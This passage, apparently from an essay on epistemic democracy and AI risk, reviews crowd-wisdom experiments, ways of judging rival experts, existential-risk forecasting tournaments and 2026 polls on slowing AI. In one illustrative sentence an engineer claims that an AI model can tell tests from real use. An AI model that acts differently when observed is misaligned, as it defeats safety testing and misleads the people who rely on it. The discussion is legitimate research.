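Changing how voters get their information may be more useful to both epistemic democrats and epistocrats than changing who votes. When Yu and Opfer presented the same data as shaded lines instead of a table, accuracy was 75 percent higher, whether or not the answer suited people's politics. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, found that political bias fell significantly when they simplified the problem. Kahan and colleagues recommend using speakers from different cultural groups, so that nobody has to side with an opponent to accept the evidence. These remedies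 work best when somebody already knows what the data show. There is no such table of data for the chance of an AI catastrophe, and choosing speakers would mean choosing between experts who disagree.

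## Experiments on crowds whose members influence one another

Voters learn from one another as well as from test reports and party leaders. In the jury theorems, learning from one another is mostly a danger, because people who copy each other make the same mistakes. Several research teams have tested how large the danger is by asking a group a factual question, letting its members see one another's answers, and checking whether the group's average moves towards the truth.

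For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues divided 144 students at ETH Zürich into 12 groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and gave five estimates for each of six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. On two questions they saw nobody else's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's individual answers. An estimate within 10 percent of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs.

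When the students could see one another's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. The estimates also tended to shift so that the true answer lay nearer the edge of the group's range than the middle, while the students grew more confident. A minister who consulted 12 advisers after they had discussed their answers might see close agreement and wrongly conclude that the answer was well established.

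Lorenz and colleagues conclude that influence undermines the wisdom of crowds. But the formula Landemore uses for averaged guesses implies that if the variance of the guesses falls while the group's error stays the same, the members have become more accurate on average. The psychologist Simon Farrell found this improvement when he reanalysed the data, as Becker (2018) notes in the doctoral thesis *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. Narrowing the spread of guesses can be useful even if their average gets no better. When several companies could each release a dangerous AI model, for example, it can restrain the most optimistic one.

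### Networks with and without a centre

Becker's thesis includes a larger experiment, which Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) published under the same title. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar. Participants had a minute for each answer and could earn up to $2.50 for an exact one.

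The experiment had 13 trials, each with two networks of 40 people. In one network everyone had the same number of contacts, and in the other a randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. Participants answered once alone, then twice more after seeing the average answer of their contacts. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43 percent, but this time the error of the group's average estimate also fell, by 10 percent. The average individual's error fell by 23 percent. Among people who revised alone, individual error fell by only 3 percent and the group average didn't improve significantly.

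The centralised networks showed no reliable change overall, because the result depended on the central person. The error of the group's average fell by 43 percent when that person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away. A central person can help even with an estimate less accurate than the group's average. If the truth is 100 and the average is 90, someone in the centre who says 120 still pulls the group in the right direction.

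Becker argues that Lorenz's experiment was too small to detect the improvement. That is plausible, since a 10 percent reduction in the group's error is easy to miss. But about nine-tenths of the error remained after two rounds of exchanging estimates.

### Why accurate people need to be stubborn

Becker and colleagues explain their results with a model that DeGroot published in 1974. After each round, a person's estimate becomes

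w × (own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average estimate of contacts),

where w measures how much weight people give their own view. If everyone sees the same group average, the average moves in the next round by exactly the covariance between w and the estimates. It therefore falls if people with low estimates are the most stubborn, and rises if people with high estimates are.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 160 and 220, so their average is 160. If all three move halfway towards the average, the average stays at 160. If the person who guessed 100 doesn't move, the average falls to 150, closer to the truth. If the person who guessed 220 doesn't move instead, it rises to 170.

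In the experiment, accurate people tended to revise less, even after allowing for how far they were from their contacts' average. The correlation between a person's initial error and the size of their revision was a modest 0.25, but the equal networks where this tendency was strongest improved the most. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) proposes using the same tendency by taking into account how strongly each person resists influence.

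A central position can matter much more than stubbornness. In an extreme network, 39 people see only the central person's estimate, and the central person sees the average of theirs. If everyone moves halfway toward the figure they see each round, the group settles on an estimate that gives the central person's initial estimate as much weight as the other 39 combined. This resembles the opinion leader in the voting models, except that estimates, unlike votes, can change gradually.

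Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence on the wisdom of the crowd*, a reanalysis of data on 2,885 people, finds that the effect of centralisation depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. Following one central person can be more accurate than adopting the crowd's average. In the Zürich data, individual first estimates were closer to the truth than the simple average nearly four times out of five, because a few very high guesses raised the average. A group that followed a randomly chosen student would therefore usually have done better than one that settled on that average.

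### Crowds from a single party

In 2019 Becker, Ethan Porter and Centola tested whether influence still helps when everyone in a group supports the same party. According to *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), the 1,120 participants were Democrats and Republicans, who answered factual questions on which the two parties' supporters tend to differ, such as the unemployment rate under President Obama. People in groups of 35 saw the average answer of four others from their own party and revised their estimates twice.

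In such groups, both parties' average estimates moved towards the truth, and the gap between the parties narrowed. On Chuang and colleagues' measure, the average error fell by 33 percent of the true value, give or take about 7. A fall of that size would turn an estimate 80 percent too high into one 47 percent too high.

On the unemployment question, both parties guessed too high, Republicans more so, so averaging the two parties' guesses would not have removed the error they shared. Influence within each party reduced that error, probably because the more accurate members again revised their estimates less.

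This is good evidence that hearing only from one's own side doesn't always make people less accurate. But the participants saw only a number, not arguments or statements from party leaders. Kahan's theory predicts the most trouble where a belief has become a sign of group membership, and few people treat their estimate of the unemployment rate that way.

### Small groups that argue

Participants in these experiments exchanged numbers but no reasons. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues let participants discuss the questions. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015, they asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer, and afterwards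 everyone answered alone again.

Navajas and colleagues found that the average of four groups' agreed answers had 49 percent less error than the average of 1,400 individuals' first answers. They then repeated the procedure with 100 students in a laboratory, and the average of four groups was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 people at the original event. The students' own knowledge may explain part of the second result, since they were not a sample of the event's audience.

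The groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers, so discussion removed some of the shared error that averaging leaves. Having a second chance to answer explains little of this improvement, because on questions nobody had discussed, second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 percent. Navajas and colleagues also tried seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and none was as accurate as the groups. Most of the students said they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

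Keeping the groups separate also helped. Discussion brought answers within each group closer together but moved different groups' answers further apart, so their errors were more likely to cancel. The average of the answers that five people from five different groups gave after discussion was more accurate than the average of the whole audience's first answers. A government seeking citizens' advice on AI risk might therefore learn more from several separate panels than from one large one, though the panels would still share errors if they all heard the same experts.

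In a 2025 follow-up, which Tom Stafford discusses in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues attribute the groups' success to splitting problems into parts. To estimate the number of goals in a football tournament, for example, a group can multiply the number of matches by the usual number of goals per match. A group can likewise estimate the probability of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. But nobody can look up those probabilities, and small changes in them compound. If a disaster requires five steps and each has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the probability of the disaster is about 3 percent. At 70 percent per step, it is about 17 percent.

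### Why a new hazard is different

Participants in all four experiments estimated ordinary quantities that the researchers could look up, never the probability of a rare event. The stakes were small payments at most, and nobody's job or safety depended on the group's answer. Judging the risk of technological catastrophe differs in these respects, which matters because influence helps only if stubborn people tend to be right.

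Someone who once read the height of the Eiffel Tower has a good reason to ignore other people's guesses. On AI catastrophe, people may instead be stubborn because they have spent years warning about the danger, or because they work for a company that would lose money if others took it seriously. Their stubbornness could then pull the average away from the truth, and nobody would be able to tell. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports experiments in which a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from people who admitted they were undecided. A danger that past experience leads people to wrongly dismiss would be tricky in this sense.

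A crowd's general success on quizzes is also weak evidence of how well it will do on any single question. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, based on more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions, found that crowds did much better on some questions than on others and that social influence sometimes caused herding.

Becker warns that influence seems to correct wrong numerical estimates but may spread wrong yes-or-no beliefs, such as those that decide a referendum, because confident people tend to be right only when the majority already is. Suppose 55 percent of a large public wrongly thinks a technology is safe, and everyone then adopts the majority view among five people picked at random. The wrong side grows to 59 percent, and after two more rounds it reaches 80 percent. The order of decisions can matter too. In a model by the economist Abhijit Banerjee, people choose in turn after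 seeing earlier choices, and a single person with misleading evidence can lead everyone else astray by choosing first. National regulators who approve a new AI model one after another could make this mistake.

Even combining people's estimates is harder when the truth is unknown. In the Zürich experiment, the simple average of the guesses for the number of murders was 838, and the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very high guesses, was 174. The true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues could justify using the geometric mean because they knew the answers. Suppose nine people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a tenth puts it at 50 percent. The simple average is about 5 percent and the geometric mean about 0.2 percent, and no record of past catastrophes shows which is better, or whether the tenth person is a crank or the only one who has understood the problem.

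### When everyone asks the same AI model

Voters can also ask an AI model what to think. If millions of people consult the same few models, each model is in much the same position as the central person in Becker's networks.

Advice of this kind can make every individual more accurate but the crowd less accurate. Suppose 1,000 people estimate a quantity independently, with no shared bias and errors whose standard deviation is 40. Their average will typically be off by about 1.3. Now they all consult one AI model, whose own error has a standard deviation of 10, and move halfway towards its answer. Each person's typical error falls to about 21, but the crowd's average is now typically off by 5, because everyone's estimate includes half of the model's error and averaging doesn't remove it. Although the correlation between two people's errors is only 0.06, the average of all 1,000 estimates is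 now only about as accurate as the average of 17 independent estimates with the same typical individual error.

If the people were divided equally among four models with independent errors, the crowd's typical error would be about 2.6. But models trained on much the same text probably don't have independent errors, so four models may protect the crowd little more than one would.

Consulting the single model can help, however, if people already share a large error. If misleading news reports had made people's estimates 20 too high on average, consulting it would reduce the crowd's typical error from 20 to about 11. Voters' errors about AI risk are probably correlated already, so a shared adviser could improve their judgment, provided it was more accurate than they were and its estimate didn't come from the same reports. But nobody can yet check a model's accuracy on an unprecedented danger,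 and the companies that train the models have a commercial interest in the answer.

AI models may also be poor substitutes for a human crowd. When Chuang and colleagues repeated the partisan experiment with language models playing Democrats and Republicans, the best version given only instructions reduced the average error by about 8 percent of the true value, compared with 33 percent for people. Asking the same model to reason step by step cut the improvement to about 1 percent. A version trained on people's answers to some of the questions reduced the error on those questions by about 22 percent. The models were from 2023, and current ones may behave differently.

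*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) proposes combining people and language models in one crowd to reduce bias. This seems most promising if people answer before they see the models' answers, because this keeps their errors separate from the models'. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to consult one shared model, one of several models, or none, and comparing the groups' average errors. The test would need to include questions that the models answer confidently but wrongly, since a shared model would do the most harm on those.

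## Forecasting tournaments and the problem of choosing the experts

An epistocracy can't give power to experts until somebody has decided who the experts are. Voters in a democracy make the same decision less formally when they choose which of two disagreeing scientists on television to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose well without the years of study needed to judge the question directly.

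Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows far more truths about a subject than most people do and can use that knowledge to answer new questions correctly. In a weaker sense, an expert is anyone who knows the evidence and arguments thoroughly, even if their conclusions are wrong. Many people are experts on AI catastrophe in the weaker sense, but whether anyone is an expert in the stronger sense depends on whose conclusions are true, which is disputed.

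He suggests five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to compare rival experts:

- the arguments they give, and how well they answer each other's;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal qualifications;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

### Arguments, agreement and credentials

Laypeople usually can't check the technical claims in an expert's argument. Suppose one engineer says that a new AI model is safe because it behaved well in tests, and another replies that the model can distinguish tests from real use. Most voters couldn't examine the evidence for either claim, but they might notice that the second engineer answers every objection while the first leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this "dialectical superiority" as some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that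 a well-coached speaker can appear better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks such evidence is of little use, because a well-prepared debater will outperform any expert who isn't also good at debating.

Agreement among experts looks like better evidence, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If one expert, X, already believes a claim, then learning that a second expert, Y, believes it too multiplies the odds in its favour by

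P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is false).

Suppose a layperson thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that an expert is three times as likely to give a warning if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. One warning raises the probability of danger to 75 percent. A second warning raises it to 90 percent if the second expert judged independently, but leaves it at 75 percent if that expert would have repeated the first warning whether or not it was true. The probability also stays at 75 percent if the second expert repeats only 80 percent of the first expert's warnings, as long as he is equally likely to repeat true and false ones. Even fifty warnings repeated in this way would leave the probability at 75 percent.

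In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that agreement can have some value even when it isn't independent. For example, if a follower compared several gurus before choosing one, the choice took some judgment and so may be evidence that the guru is reliable.

Good scientists depend on one another all the time, which Levy sees as a practical difficulty. A biologist relies on evolutionary theory without testing it personally, and co-authors often can't check each other's work. Telling healthy reliance from herding takes detailed knowledge of the field. Many researchers who study the most capable AI models rely on results from the few companies that build them, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether they rely on those results too much.

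Credentials are also a form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other researchers think the holder can build and study learning systems. No degree certifies that someone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. If a university offered one, the examiners' own opinions about the danger might influence who passed.

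Elizabeth Anderson thinks ordinary citizens can tell reliable experts from unreliable ones, which would help democracy. Levy replies that people use tests like Goldman's mainly to extend the trust they already have to new people and new claims. People applying the same tests can therefore choose good or bad experts, depending on how good their trusted sources are. An epistocracy would have the same problem, because most of the officials who chose its experts would be laypeople themselves.

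### Interests on both sides

Goldman advises a layperson with nothing else to go on to trust an unbiased expert over one with a clear bias. He cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profits, 38 percent had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies.

It is hard to find an expert on AI risk with no stake in the answer. Employees of AI companies have a financial interest, but safety advocates also have a stake, because their organisations raise money by warning of the danger and their reputations depend on those warnings. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and outsiders will find this hard to detect.

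In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe subtler biases. They argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes them more ready to believe it could end the world. They add that among people who work on AI safety, naming a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. If so, Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition applies to some of the experts as well as to voters.

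Resignations give a layperson some information about motives. Suppose a safety researcher leaves an AI company, gives up valuable shares and says publicly that the company's models are dangerous. The warning is unlikely to be motivated by money, but the researcher could still be mistaken, or could be seeking the approval of other safety advocates. Resignations also affect surveys of a company's staff, because if the most worried employees leave, those who remain will report less worry on average, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

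The test of interests therefore gives no clear answer on AI risk, and even a clearly biased expert may be right. The test gives good reason to distrust a safety report that only the developer has checked, and equally good reason to ask who funds the group that disputes it.

### The persuasion tournament

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. His example is an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only someone with special knowledge can predict it today, but anyone in the city will be able to check the prediction on the day. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if laypeople can't follow the reasoning. The corresponding check for an AI catastrophe would come too late, so researchers have looked at people's records on other questions.

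The largest such effort is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They made forecasts for dates up to 2100, first alone and then in teams, where they exchanged written arguments and could revise their answers. Since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

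The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the last from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
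| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1 percent or less.

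Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, and suggest that people instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

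That pattern could come from a consistent theory of the danger as well as from a biased search for evidence. Someone who expects danger only from AI far more capable than today's would sensibly forecast a few ordinary years followed by a dangerous century. The pattern therefore doesn't show which side was reasoning badly.

The tournament's format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. In comments on the announcement, participants described slow written exchanges in teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The groups of five in Buenos Aires, who talked face to face, were much better at correcting each other, though their questions were far easier.

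The experts who took part were also probably not typical of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People may join the movement because they have studied the danger, so this doesn't show that the experts were wrong. But if many of them learned about the danger from the same books and friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

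A later Forecasting Research Institute project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. An epistocrat would get very different policies depending on which group they gave power to.

### What the first results showed

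By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

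| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These results favour the experts, but less strongly than four independent results would, because faster general progress in language models would raise the scores on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, a layperson who began by trusting both groups equally should now think the experts about 65 times as likely as the other group to be the better guides to AI progress. If all four results reflect a single surprise, the factor is only between two and four.

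The experts may also have expected technology to advance quickly. On climate technology, this made them less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' estimate was nearly twice the superforecasters'. Specialists in both fields were more optimistic about progress than the superforecasters, but only the AI specialists were more accurate. Different specialists answered the AI and climate questions, so the climate results don't show that the AI experts were lucky.

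Across all the settled questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is among the best evidence for the epistocrat's claim that some people judge the future better than others. However, the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. The no-change formula did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

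The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. So combining judgments helped even among selected people, as epistemic democrats would expect.

The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various long-range risks were all close to zero, so good forecasters can't settle the argument. They disagree about as much as everyone else. The results do weaken one argument for low estimates, that AI always develops more slowly than enthusiasts predict. But someone can accept that AI is advancing faster than expected and still doubt that it will kill anybody, so accuracy about benchmarks tests only part of what an extinction forecast depends on.

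Participants who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. But anyone whose views are close to the group's average will find that average easier to guess, and the average could be wrong.

### Forecasts from the expert panel

The institute now surveys a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the choice of experts matters about as much as how uncertain each one is.

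Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader found an error in how the institute had presented one question that involved predicting other people's judgments, and the institute then revised its report.

In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the general public 35 percent. Participants most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

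In Slovic's study of nuclear power, the public was far more worried than the experts. Here the public expects less harm than the experts do, so giving experts more power might lead to more precautions against accidents of this size. But nobody knows yet whose forecast is better, and a single outcome would be weak evidence. If the event happens by 2050, that will favour the experts' forecast over the public's by a factor of only 1.8, and if it doesn't, that will favour the public's by a factor of 1.7.

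The institute also asked about AI-caused catastrophe, using the tournament's definition. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI develops before 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by then, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
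| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one.

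The institute's summary gives the public's forecast only for the smaller event. The public's forecast for catastrophe would be hard to interpret anyway. When the institute surveyed the public for the 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. The two versions may also have included different examples of small probabilities, which could explain much of the gap. Estimates this sensitive to the wording of a question are a poor basis for policy, but nobody has shown how much the same change would affect experts.

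### A second panel and a different meaning of catastrophe

Another group of experts gave much higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report what 272 experts thought in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answered again, over three rounds, a procedure known as the Delphi method. They thought that if organisations carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results within five years. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

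"Catastrophic" had a much broader meaning here than in the tournament. It covered one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible such as privacy or democratic norms. The 21.5 percent figure is therefore not directly comparable with the other panel's 1 percent for 2030, because the two panels answered different questions.

Even allowing for this, the panels seem to disagree. The longitudinal panel's experts gave a 62 percent chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. This implies a chance of about 16 percent by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to a single kind of risk, over a slightly shorter period, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. The intangible harms may explain part of the gap. The Delphi study also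 reports averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the other panel reports medians. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the data or the analysis. Some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. Anonymity makes it easier for them to be frank but harder for readers to check whether people at AI companies answered differently from the rest.

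MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the study's experts considered users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for dealing with them. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that competition gives laboratories and governments little incentive to slow down. An epistocracy that drew its experts mainly from AI companies would therefore give more power to people whose employers gain from taking the risk, and less to the people most exposed to it.

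### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the best exercise of its kind but think governments should not base policy on its estimates of existential risk. There are no past events similar to human extinction from AI from which to calculate a frequency. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers how AI will develop and how governments will respond. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

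They add that a track record can hardly reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1 percent. By their calculation, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the more accurate forecaster scores better.

That figure is so large because the two forecasters in their example predict different events. If they predicted the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, and a test limited to events with true probabilities below 1 percent would need only a thousand or so. A simpler test is possible if someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent disasters. If none happened, that would be fairly strong evidence of exaggeration, because there would be only a 5 percent chance of this result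 if the forecasts were correct. Exaggeration can therefore be detected, at least when there are enough rare events to test. Skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures may not carry over to AI, however, which is the harder problem and the one Narayanan and Kapoor raise first.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust superforecasters more than AI experts, if one has to trust either, looks weaker than it did when they wrote their essay in 2024. They relied on earlier research in which trained forecasters outperformed specialists. In results published in 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the specialists did better on AI milestones, a kind of forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor do consider useful.

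Like Estlund, Narayanan and Kapoor want political power to rest on reasons that people could accept, and they don't think an unexplained number is such a reason. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help whether the risk is large or small. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would make things worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof only on people who want restrictions, so they treat action and inaction differently, as Brennan's competence principle does.

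How much the unreliability matters also depends on the stakes. If a missed catastrophe is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, precautions are justified when the risk is above about 0.1 percent. Even the sceptics in the 22-person study were just above that threshold, at 0.12 percent, so they and the concerned group should support the same precautions. If a missed catastrophe is only 100 times worse, the threshold is about 1 percent and the two groups should disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly warn against inflating this ratio by counting all future generations, but even without doing so, a government can find a very rough estimate sufficient for some decisions.

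In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) would keep numerical estimates but replace the single probability with two figures, Belief and Plausibility. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the evidence firmly supports a star on only one side of six, and rules it out on only two. Belief in a star is therefore 1/6, and its Plausibility, which counts every side that could still have a star, is 4/6. The difference of 3/6 measures ignorance about the three unseen sides.

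An expert on AI could likewise divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is then C, and Plausibility is C + I. In Lohn's examples, the usual single probability corresponds to

C / (C + N).

Two experts can therefore both say 25 percent and mean very different things. One may have the values 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which leave no room for ignorance. The other may have 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which means that they know almost nothing either way. Lohn advises also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This would take little effort, and it might show that some people who seem to disagree about the danger actually disagree about how to turn ignorance into a number.

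The method still depends on knowing which experts to trust. Lohn lets an analyst discount an expert's answer according to how reliable the expert is, and gives the example of two witnesses who accuse different people of the same murder. One is 80 percent reliable and the other 75 percent. They can't both be reliable, and if neither's reliability depends on the other's, excluding that possibility leaves a 50 percent chance that only the first is reliable, a 37.5 percent chance that only the second is, and a 12.5 percent chance that neither is. With AI experts, the analyst would first have to estimate how reliable each one is, and Goldman's tests don't provide such percentages.

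Separating ignorance from evidence also doesn't tell a government what to do about ignorance. If the Belief in a catastrophe is 0.1 percent and its Plausibility is 99.7 percent, a cautious government could ban the technology because there is almost no evidence against a catastrophe, and a bolder one could allow it because there is almost no evidence for one. Both could accept everything the experts told them, since they disagree only about how much risk to accept when nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is.

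## Surveys of the public and of experts on slowing AI

People don't need technical knowledge to know how much risk they are willing to accept. In September 2026, several American pollsters asked them about AI. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said "too quickly". *Will AI harm humans?* (Salvanto et al., CBS News, 2026) summarizes a poll from the same month as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

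Public First asked 2,064 adults about the danger itself in an online poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Newspapers added these up to "about two-thirds". But one person may call a 1 percent risk moderate while another uses the word only for a 30 percent risk. "Could" is also ambiguous, because someone can be almost certain that a thing could happen without thinking it likely. The answers show that the worry is widespread, but they can't be turned into a probability. When forecasters asked for actual probabilities of a large AI accident, the public gave lower figures than the experts did.

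### What people could choose between

Most Americans seem to want more caution, but the share who want a halt depends on the alternatives offered. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey released on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what AI companies should do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) describes a survey that asked registered voters to weigh caution against competition with China.

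| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause because AI is already "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Support or oppose each approach separately | Just under two-thirds support an immediate pause until safety is proven, nearly three-quarters support slow, heavily regulated development |
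| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

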